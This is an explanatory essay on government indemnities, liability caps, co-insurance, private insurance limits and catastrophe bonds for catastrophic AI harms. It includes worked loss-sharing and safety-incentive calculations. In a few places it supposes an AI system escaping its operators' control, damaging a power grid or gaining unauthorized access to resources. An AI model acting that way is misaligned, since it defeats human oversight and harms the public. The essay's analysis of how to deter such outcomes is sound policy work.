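# Liability Sharing and Co-insurance in Government Indemnities for Catastrophic AI Harms

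## What a government indemnity does and how a loss is divided

A government indemnity is a state's promise to pay the damages a company owes to people it has harmed, either in full or above a stated amount. Governments have made this or similar promises for nuclear power, space launches, vaccines and terrorism insurance. Since about 2024, some researchers have argued for a similar promise to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. None of these AI proposals appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that a group of business leaders in the United States was still calling for AI liability rules of any kind.

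The promise would cover catastrophic AI harm, meaning harm to third parties that exceeds what the developer or any one insurer could pay. An attacker might use a model to build a biological weapon, for example, or a system might escape its operators' control and damage a power grid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, puts the threshold for "societal-scale" risk at about $50 billion in losses. For comparison, it puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at over $10 trillion. Private insurers currently sell AI developers coverage for only a small fraction of such sums.

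### The victim's claim

An indemnity covers only what a developer owes, so the victim first needs a valid claim against the developer. The victim sues under tort law, which compensates people for harm even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. The victim must show that the developer's conduct or product caused the damage. If the claim succeeds, the court sets an amount or the two sides settle on one, and the developer or its insurer pays.

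Under the ordinary rule of negligence, the victim must also prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so developers already face liability if they carelessly develop, store or release a system that injures people or damages property. Someone whose hospital closed after an AI-assisted cyberattack might point to a test the developer skipped, or to a safeguard a careful company would have installed.

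Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove negligence. The law applies it to activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) makes the same argument, citing the admission by AI's creators that they do not know what their technology can do, for good or ill. However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that "strict" products liability in the United States has drifted back towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings, so a victim of a bad design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

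The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more for AI than for most products, because fault may be so hard to prove. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page on an American Law Institute project, reports that many tort scholars favour strict liability because they think the opacity of AI decisions will usually defeat a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes that courts keep negligence but extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, and borrow from products liability a malfunction doctrine, under which the failure itself can serve as evidence.

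American law has not settled who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, and few precedents divide responsibility between the developer and the user who gave the instructions. This uncertainty affects what any indemnity would pay. If courts apply negligence and find that a developer was careful, the developer owes nothing, so the state owes nothing and the victims receive nothing. Under strict liability, the same indemnity would commit public money to every accident within its terms.

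### Indemnity, reinsurance, cap, immunity and bailout

Public debate often runs together five arrangements that have very different results for victims.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity | The developer pays its share and the state pays the rest of the developer's debt | Full damages, up to any limit on the state's promise |
| Government reinsurance | The developer's insurer pays the claim, and the state reimburses part of the insurer's cost | Damages up to the limit of the insurance policy, plus whatever the developer can pay beyond it |
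| Liability cap | The developer pays up to the cap | Damages up to the cap, and nothing above it unless a separate law supplies the money |
| Immunity | Nobody | Nothing from the developer |
| Bailout | The state pays, by a decision it makes after the event | Anything from full relief to nothing, depending on whom the state chooses to rescue |

The US terrorism programme provides reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, while the nuclear programme indemnifies plant operators. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, prefers an indemnity for AI because the state deals directly with the company that creates the risk and can charge it accordingly. However, no private insurer then has its own money at stake in that layer, so the state has to inspect and price the risk itself or find someone else to do it.

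A liability cap and an indemnity both protect the developer from a ruinous bill, but a cap reduces the amount owed to victims, while an indemnity changes only who pays it. Suppose an accident causes $500 billion of damage. With a $60 billion cap and no other source of money, the victims would share $60 billion, whereas a government indemnity for everything above $60 billion would pay them in full.

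*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict liability that falls on the developer alone, up to a fixed cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", defined as events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The cap is less generous to developers than it looks. Trout observes that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a cap set well above the company's likely assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make more money available than unlimited liability does today. He also thinks that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. That figure is a judgment, and he offers no data for it.

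Immunity removes the injured party's legal claim. The best-known example in technology is Section 230, a 1996 provision of US federal law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. It may not help AI companies much because their models contribute to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

In November 2026, members of President Trump's AI task force proposed a narrower step. They urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, hoping that companies would report more of them. This step would not compensate victims, so it is not an indemnity. Its scope is less clear. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting, links it to the standards agencies use when taking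 regulatory action. In their opinion piece *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer interpret it as protection from damages.

The same piece shows how loosely people use these words. It mainly criticizes a bill on permits and energy policy that the writers think would set the stage for "indemnifying" the technology sector, although they accept that the bill pledges no taxpayer funds outright. They call it a covert bailout, a term from the law professor Cheryl Block. Block calls a bailout overt when the government provides cash or credit guarantees, and covert when it helps a struggling business through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition.

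An indemnity differs from a bailout mainly in that the government agrees to it before a disaster, when it can still charge a fee for the risk, set a deductible and require safety measures as a condition of cover. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to withhold relief from disaster victims or to let a critical industry fail, so the public already carries part of the risk and gets nothing in return. The most disputed question in the field is whether this justifies a formal promise, and opponents fear that a written guarantee would make a rescue certain.

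### Dividing the loss

An indemnity that covered the entire loss would leave the developer with no financial stake in avoiding it. Insurers faced this problem long ago, and the tools for sharing a loss come from their contracts.

The *deductible* is the first part of the loss, which the developer pays alone. It is also called a retention, although insurers sometimes distinguish the two. As Trout and colleagues use the terms, a policyholder with a self-insured retention usually manages the claims within that amount itself, and the amount does not count toward the policy's limit.

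*Co-insurance* is a fixed percentage of the loss above the deductible, which the developer must pay in addition to the deductible itself. The National Alliance Research Academy's *Insurance Glossary of Terms* defines it this way for health cover, where a patient might pay 20% of each bill once the deductible is used up. Commercial insurers also use the word when several companies split one policy, in which case the policyholder need not bear any of the loss. The first sense is the one that matters for an indemnity.

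A *layer* is a band of loss between a lower and an upper amount, assigned to one payer. A developer might take the first $10 billion, an industry pool the next $40 billion and the state everything above $50 billion. The state's cover is a *backstop* when it pays only after private layers run out. The *upper limit* is the amount at which the cover stops.

With a deductible and co-insurance only, a short rule divides any loss. Let L be the loss, D the deductible and c the co-insurance rate. If L is no greater than D, the developer pays all of it. If L is greater than D:

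**Developer's share = D + c(L − D)**

**State's share = (1 − c)(L − D)**

Take a $500 billion loss with a $10 billion deductible and 10% co-insurance. The developer pays the first $10 billion. Of the remaining $490 billion it pays a tenth, or $49 billion, which brings its bill to $59 billion. The state pays the other $441 billion. The same terms give quite different proportions for smaller losses:

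| Loss | Developer pays | State pays | Developer's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 | 100% |
| $50 billion | $14 billion | $36 billion | 28% |
| $100 billion | $19 billion | $81 billion | 19% |
| $500 billion | $59 billion | $441 billion | 11.8% |

The last column falls as the loss grows, but above the deductible the developer still pays ten cents of each *additional* dollar. That ten-cent share affects whether the developer will spend money to make a large accident smaller more than the figure in the last column does.

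The result changes considerably if the state covers losses only up to an upper limit of, say, $300 billion. For a $500 billion loss, the state now pays 90% of the $290 billion between the deductible and the limit, which is $261 billion. The developer owes the remaining $239 billion, made up of $39 billion under the sharing rule and the $200 billion above the limit. If the law also caps the developer's liability at $39 billion, the victims bear that $200 billion.

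In all of these calculations, L is the damages that courts award, which can be far less than the damage to society. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of about $150 billion, in 2026 dollars, for the direct losses and lost output from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Loss of life and property accounted for $56 billion of this. Much of the rest came from consumer fear and a stalled economy. People seldom recover such losses in court, so even an indemnity with no upper limit would leave them with the people who suffered them.

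### Two obstacles to careful conduct

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, stresses that large firms can be judgment-proof as well as poor individuals, though for a rich firm this matters only in a catastrophe. A developer with $40 billion in assets loses $40 billion whether its model does $40 billion of damage or $500 billion. A precaution that would reduce the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion would save the public $400 billion and the company nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no reason to pay for it. Trout reviews studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of this effect among polluting firms, but there is no comparable record for AI.

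Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Any indemnity creates some, and the more the state covers, the more room there is for it. Insurers respond with deductibles, co-payments, premiums that reflect each customer's risk, inspections and safety conditions, and a state could use all of these. Even without an indemnity, though, a developer that expects a rescue already has less reason to be cautious, a problem economists call charity hazard. Trout, who now works for a start-up that insures AI risks, counts charity hazard among the distortions that well-designed insurance can correct.

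Designers of an indemnity therefore want three results that conflict: full compensation for victims, an industry that survives the accident, and developers who still have a reason to be careful. In the $500 billion case, a developer with $40 billion cannot pay its $59 billion share, so it goes bankrupt and the victims are $19 billion short unless the state covers that too. On these terms the developer can pay its full share of a loss up to $310 billion, and above that it is judgment-proof again. Cutting the co-insurance rate to 5% would lower its share of the $500 billion loss to $34.5 billion, which it could pay and survive. But each dollar of harm above the deductible would then cost the developer only five cents, which would give it less reason to be careful.

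## Why private insurance stops short of catastrophic AI losses

A developer that cannot pay its share of a large loss could in principle insure it, as companies in most industries do. If private insurers sold AI developers enough cover, there would be little need for a government indemnity, but so far they sell very little. The largest AI policy that the press has reported covers up to about $300 million, while the losses at issue run to tens or hundreds of billions. Part of the shortage exists because the market is young and may pass as insurers gain experience, but the rest results from how insurance works.

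### Independent and correlated losses

An insurer collects premiums from many policyholders and pays the few who suffer a loss. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in any year, and one company's loss doesn't make another's more likely. The insurer should expect ten losses a year, costing $100 million in total. The actual number will fall between 5 and 15 in more than nine years out of ten. With $200 million on hand, the insurer can pay every claim unless more than 20 companies suffer losses in the same year, which would happen less than once in 600 years.

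Now suppose that all 1,000 companies depend on the same AI model, and that only a fault in this model can hurt them. The chance of a fault is 1% a year. Each company's risk and the average yearly cost are the same as before, but the insurer could now face claims from all 1,000 companies at once.

| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $100 million | $100 million |
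| Most years | 5 to 15 losses | No losses |
| A once-in-a-century year | About 18 losses, costing $180 million | 1,000 losses, costing $10 billion |

To pay its claims when companies share a model, the insurer needs $10 billion on hand instead of $200 million. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking their money, the insurer must earn them $500 million a year instead of $10 million. Once it adds the expected claims, it has to charge each company about $600,000, compared with $110,000 when losses are independent. Both premiums cover the same 1% chance of losing $10 million, and many companies would refuse to pay the higher one.

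Real groups of policyholders lie between these extremes. Let σ² be the variance of one company's loss (a measure of how widely it swings around its average), n the number of companies, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. Then:

**Variance of the average loss = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]**

Adding policyholders shrinks the part of the variance in the average loss that comes from independent risks towards zero, but doesn't reduce the part that comes from correlation between losses. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of losses among 1,000 companies is about 32 a year, compared with about 3 if losses were independent, and insuring more companies would barely reduce the risk per company.

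AI creates this kind of dependence because thousands of unrelated companies build on a handful of models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that makes the same diagnostic error in every hospital using it. Ordinary software failed in a similar way in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

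Insurers can pass part of this risk to reinsurers, which might hold it alongside the risk of Japanese earthquakes and Florida hurricanes. Correlation among AI policyholders matters less in such a mixed portfolio, provided the possible AI loss is small compared with the reinsurer's capital. A catastrophic loss would be too large to meet that condition, and it could also trigger property, cyber and liability policies at once.

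A simpler problem is that there are too few developers for losses to average out, even if their risks are uncorrelated. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance a year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected cost would be $5 billion a year. About 95 years out of 100 would pass without a claim, but a single claim would use up 20 years of expected costs.

### The nine criteria of insurability

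Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Assessment for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance at a roughly known rate | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
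| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that it can survive | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Misinformation or regulatory fines could be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the odds | Data are scarce, but losses should become frequent enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage their risks |
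| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond the means of small firms |
| Coverage limits | Policies large enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased output may make policymakers reluctant |
| Legal permissibility | Clear and lawful terms | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

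The report by Jia and colleagues grades each criterion by colour, with red for a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. CSIS gives two incompatible counts of these grades. One has three red, five yellow and one green, with maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the reds. The other, in its summary of key judgments, replaces average loss with loss frequency and puts all six remaining criteria at risk. The first count fits the report better, since Jia and colleagues expect loss frequency to become sufficient. The exact count matters little, because they call the grading subjective and the boundary between yellow and red debatable.

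More importantly, they were assessing the ordinary business risks of generative AI, such as copyright claims and wrong answers to customers. A catastrophe would be harder to insure on several criteria. The clearest is loss frequency, because ordinary errors will produce thousands of claims for insurers to study, while an AI-assisted pandemic might happen once or never. Actuaries also rely on losses being random, which they would not be if an attacker chose the most damaging moment.

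Average losses are hard to estimate even for AI incidents that have already occurred. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. With a range that wide, insurers have little to base a premium on.

The lack of information makes moral hazard harder to control and leads to adverse selection, in which the customers with the most dangerous systems are the most eager to buy cover. Jia and colleagues found signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. Over 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and demand was higher among companies that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures. The most capable models are among the hardest to inspect. For example, Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, so underwriters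 cannot examine it well enough to judge what it can do. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Insurers can do part of the work of pricing catastrophic risk without data on past losses. Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. One such exercise, an attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radiation, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same exercise for AI catastrophes and point out that the existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. It would help insurers estimate the size of a loss but not its likelihood, and they need both to set a premium.

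### What insurers sold in 2026

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and maps three ways that business policies now treat AI. Some policies expressly cover AI losses, and others exclude them. Older policies often do not mention AI, which leaves insurers with "silent" exposure they may never have priced. Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category.

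Insurance that expressly covers AI risks is available only in small amounts. Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, also caps its policy on AI model errors at $50 million.

OpenAI has more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through Aon. That would pay 0.06% of a $500 billion loss, and it would not have covered the copyright settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds. The obstacle seems to be insurers' capacity rather than demand. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company would profit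 from selling more, but Kalinich of Aon, which arranges such policies, also says that the industry lacks the capacity.

Anthropic similarly warns investors, in the registration statement for its planned share sale, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by National Law Review. It also warns that cover for some AI liabilities may be unavailable on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the filing does not measure what the market can cover, but a company seeking investors' money has little reason to exaggerate its uninsured losses.

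Insurers have been gaining the right to exclude AI from ordinary policies. On 1 January 2026 an optional exclusion for generative AI took effect in the standard liability forms that many American insurers use. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. In July the body that writes the standard forms confirmed it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

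These approvals do not show how much cover has disappeared. The insurer AIG obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to use that right. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers to object to exclusions and said it would advise clients to leave any insurer that imposed them. CSIS's count of 90 "excluded" cells in a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy overstates the gap in cover. One suitable policy may be enough for each risk, and nobody expects an employment policy, for instance, to cover patent infringement.

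For catastrophic harm, the important risks in that table are bodily injury and property damage. General liability and product liability policies still covered both. But the January 2026 exclusion lets insurers remove them from general liability policies when generative AI causes the harm, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Even an insurer that keeps the cover will pay no more than the policy's limit.

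Developers also reduce their exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A hospital that suffers losses from a faulty model may therefore recover very little from the developer, and its own AI insurance is likely to pay no more than $25 million to $50 million. These contract terms do not limit claims by people outside the contract, which are the claims a government indemnity would cover.

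### Self-insurance

A company that cannot buy enough insurance can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. The parent gives the captive capital and pays it premiums, and the captive holds the money in reserve and pays claims against the parent. The captive may also buy reinsurance for part of the risk. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them.

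A captive lets a developer set money aside in good years, before it can be spent, but adds almost nothing to the total available to victims. If a developer with $40 billion in assets moves $5 billion into a captive, victims of a $500 billion accident can still reach only $40 billion. CSIS therefore calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". The only new money comes from reinsurance the captive can buy, and reinsurers are wary of AI for the reasons already given. A mutual insurer would at least combine the money of several developers.

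Self-insurance preserves the developer's incentive to avoid losses, because its owners bear the full cost until the money runs out. However, no outsider with money at stake inspects the developer's safety measures.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond brings in money from investors outside the insurance industry. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too. The arrangement would work as follows:

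1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, known as a special purpose vehicle.
2. Investors such as hedge funds buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, the coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

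The money is already in the vehicle when disaster strikes, so victims do not have to rely on an insurer's solvency. But the bond can never pay more than investors have put in, and the coupon determines how much developers can afford to raise. The proposal calculates it from the expected yearly loss E, as a share of the collateral, and a multiple m that rewards investors for taking the risk:

**Coupon = E + mE**

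If E is 2% and m is between 4 and 6, the coupon is 10–14% of the collateral each year. Multiples for natural disaster bonds have usually been about 2 to 5, and higher for novel or poorly modelled risks. The 2% is an estimate that isn't based on any record of AI catastrophes.

The proposal then assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. Their combined $50 million would support $350–500 million of collateral, which is about the size of OpenAI's reported policy or somewhat more. If each developer issued its own bond, each bond would have only $70–100 million of collateral. The proposal suggests that regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to $3–5 billion within years. At the same coupon, $5 billion of cover would cost $500–700 million a year, and $50 billion would cost $5–7 billion.

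Investors might also demand more than this because an AI disaster, unlike most earthquakes, would probably drive down technology shares. Bondholders would then lose money just as many of their other investments were falling. The proposal's solution is for investors to bet against technology shares at the same time. That would protect them, but someone else would have to take the other side of the bet.

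The parties must also agree in advance on what triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event may not correspond to real harm. Paying when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total avoids disputes over which company was responsible, but it weakens each company's reason to be careful. One compromise would be to put money in escrow after a technical failure and release it once a court confirms liability.

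The proposal would also tie each developer's coupon to an independent safety score, so that safer companies pay less. This might be worth more than the cover, if anyone can produce a credible score. AI Frontiers argues that even a bond nobody bought would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But a sale could also fail because investors have no idea what the risk is.

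### The comparison with cyber insurance

The main dissent comes from the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026). In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and they expect explicit AI coverage to grow from its present "tiny bits". Cyber insurance began the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts to consider each kind of AI liability separately, so that difficulties with one kind do not make all of it look uninsurable.

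Insurers were slow to cover electricity and the internet, as they have been with AI, and the first cyber policies of the late 1990s had narrow terms and very low limits. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies that expressly cover AI, with limits in the billions, by 2030 if the industry coordinates on data, standards and monitoring. A market of that size could cover most AI lawsuits, including copyright settlements and claims from many fatal accidents.

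The $16.6 billion is the total for the whole American cyber insurance market, spread over many customers, whereas an AI catastrophe could cause a single large loss. Even if insurers could devote the entire sum to one $500 billion accident, it would pay for about 3% of the damage. Market growth would raise that percentage but would not make the losses independent of one another. Trout and colleagues themselves say catastrophic risks need special instruments, possibly including government backstops.

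Insurers also need time to gather data on losses. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become mainstream, and much of its data came from a series of large breaches between 2013 and 2017. AI insurers could learn from disasters in the same way, but the first catastrophic one may be too large for them to survive. CSIS overstates the difference between cyber and AI risk when it argues that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others using the same software, while a fault in a shared model might. CSIS itself cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of shared failure. Cyber insurers have kept selling policies despite some correlated risk, but they limit what they promise to pay.

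The cyber market is also a doubtful model for using insurance to improve safety. Lawfare reports that cyber insurers struggled to make customers maintain security measures, and even to identify which measures mattered most. So even if Abraham and Sharkey are right that insurers will sell plenty of AI cover, that cover may not make AI much safer.

### Three sizes of harm

Whether private insurance needs public help depends on the size of the loss. No single insurer could cover a $2 billion claim against an AI developer at today's limits, but a group might be able to, for example if forty insurers took $50 million each. Large companies already buy billions of dollars of property insurance, and Abraham and Sharkey's forecast is plausible for losses of this size. A permanent government indemnity for such losses might even slow the growth of private insurance, because developers would have less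 reason to buy it.

Some losses would exceed what the whole insurance industry is willing or able to pay. Nobody knows exactly how large an AI loss would have to be to do so, but the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has estimated that a catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The company thinks the wider economic cost could reach trillions if insurers withdrew and businesses turned away from AI. The $240 billion nuclear scenario that Carpenter and colleagues cite is of the same order as the estimated direct damage.

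Unlike insurers, a state does not need to hold the money before a disaster. It can borrow afterward and repay the debt from taxes or levies over decades. This is the strongest practical reason for public cover of the upper layers of loss, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for them. Public borrowing spreads the cost over more people and more years, but it does not make the accident smaller or less likely.

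Finally, a catastrophe could be too large for any state to compensate. A government might lose its ability to borrow, or stop functioning. Even in a smaller catastrophe, money would be a poor remedy for mass deaths. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, describes the extreme case in which AI wipes out humanity, so nobody is left to sue and nobody pays. An indemnity for such an event would be worthless to victims, and the prospect of damages would give developers no further reason to prevent it.

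Financial arrangements can then help only by making the catastrophe less likely, for example by imposing safety conditions on the developer or charging it in advance for harm that nobody could compensate. AI Frontiers makes this case for catastrophe bonds, arguing that a coupon tied to safety would reduce the risk of extinction as well as the accidents that the bonds cover. That is true only if the same precautions work against both. A developer might earn a lower coupon by protecting its model from thieves and still do nothing to stop the model from escaping its operators' control.

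## How the developer's share of a loss changes its spending on safety

A developer decides how much to spend on testing, security and safeguards before it knows whether an accident will happen. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the developer's owners would lose $500 billion in the catastrophe, the precaution is worth $500 million a year to them. If they would lose only $10 billion, it is worth $10 million. Any rule for dividing the loss therefore affects how many precautions the developer will pay for.

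### The standard model of care

Let x be the amount the developer spends on safety each year, p(x) the chance of a catastrophe in that year, and B the amount the developer would bear if one occurred. Extra spending lowers p, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. A developer that cares only about its average costs chooses x to minimise:

**x + p(x)B**

An extra dollar of spending adds one dollar to the first term and changes the second by p′(x)B, where p′(x) is the rate at which the risk changes as spending rises (a negative number, because the risk falls). At the minimum these two effects cancel out:

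**−p′(x)B = 1**

The developer keeps spending on safety until the last dollar saves it one dollar in expected losses. If it bears less of the loss (a smaller B), each precaution saves it less, so it stops sooner. If even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar, it spends nothing.

Society as a whole bears the entire loss L, so the best level of safety spending for society satisfies the same condition with L in place of B. A developer that had to pay for all the harm, and could afford to, would choose that level without regulation.

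*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies "judgment-proof" injurers, who cannot pay more than their assets are worth. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a company that makes medical diagnosis software. In the paper's basic contract, the insurer sees the company's losses but not its effort, and charges a premium that does not depend on that effort. Only the uninsured part of each loss then gives the company a financial reason to improve its software.

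### A worked example

Nobody has measured how the risk of an AI catastrophe responds to safety spending, so this example uses invented figures. A catastrophe would cause $500 billion in damages, and the developer is worth $100 billion. If it spends nothing on safety, the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year. Each extra $1 billion of yearly spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk:

**p(x) = 2% × e^(−x), with x in billions of dollars**

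For this curve, the developer's best choice is x = ln(0.02B), with x and B both in billions of dollars, when B is more than $50 billion. Below that amount, the first dollar of safety spending saves less than a dollar, so the developer spends nothing.

| Arrangement | Amount that guides the developer's choice | Yearly safety spending | Yearly risk | Spending plus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
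| Full liability, if the developer could pay it | $500 billion | $2.30 billion | 0.20% | $3.30 billion |
| Liability limited by bankruptcy | $100 billion | $0.69 billion | 1.00% | $5.69 billion |
| Indemnity with a $10 billion deductible | $10 billion | $0 | 2.00% | $10.00 billion |
| The same, plus 10% co-insurance | $59 billion | $0.17 billion | 1.69% | $8.64 billion |
| The same, plus a fee that reflects half of each change in risk | $279.5 billion | $1.72 billion | 0.36% | $3.51 billion |
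| The same, plus a fully risk-priced fee | $500 billion | $2.30 billion | 0.20% | $3.30 billion |

The last column adds the developer's safety spending to the average yearly damage, whoever pays for it. By this measure, bankruptcy costs society about $2.4 billion a year more than full liability, and a free indemnity with 10% co-insurance costs a further $3 billion. The ranking would be the same for any curve with diminishing returns to safety spending, though some of the gaps could be much smaller.

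### Deductibles, co-insurance and fees

The indemnity reduces safety spending in this example because it lowers the amount the developer stands to lose from $100 billion to $59 billion, or to $10 billion without co-insurance. In general, an indemnity without a risk-priced fee weakens prevention whenever the developer bears less of the loss than it could have paid.

Raising the co-insurance rate increases the developer's spending on safety only until the rate reaches about 18%, when its share of the loss is $100 billion, which is everything it has. The state could set a rate of 30%, but it could not collect the difference, and the developer would behave as if the rate were 18%. At rates below about 8%, the developer's share is less than $50 billion and it spends nothing on safety. So co-insurance alone can at best restore the incentives the developer would have without an indemnity, which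 were already too weak because bankruptcy limits what it can lose.

Insurance scholars disagree about how much deductibles and co-payments change behaviour. According to Trout's December 2025 review of insurance and safety, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that they are just the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout replies that even small ones can have an outsized effect, citing an experiment with American health insurance. That evidence may not apply to AI developers, because patients decide many times a year whether a visit to the doctor is worth its price, while a developer faces one enormous bill that it will probably never receive. In the example, a $10 billion deductible has no effect on the developer's spending on safety.

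A flat fee doesn't change the developer's spending on safety either. The state could charge the developer the $7.5 billion a year it expects to pay out under the version with 10% co-insurance. But the developer would owe the same fee however careful it was, so it would still spend $0.17 billion on safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that premiums based only on a company's size or the scale of its deployment would still discourage excessive activity. Developers would deploy less, but each deployment would be as dangerous as before.

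Suppose the state instead charges a risk-priced fee equal to its expected cost, which is its $441 billion share of the loss multiplied by the current chance of a catastrophe. A developer that spent nothing on safety would owe $8.8 billion a year. Spending $2.30 billion on safety would cut the fee to about $0.9 billion, saving the developer more than it spent. Its total cost would be the same as if it were liable for the whole $500 billion, but it wouldn't need to have $500 billion because it pays for the risk each year.

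An imperfect fee can still achieve most of the improvement. If the fee changes by only half as much as the expected cost, the developer spends $1.72 billion and the risk falls to 0.36%. However, the state needs some way to observe how careful the developer is, and setting the fee is itself hard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, similarly concluded that compulsory private insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe care and to weaken them when they cannot.

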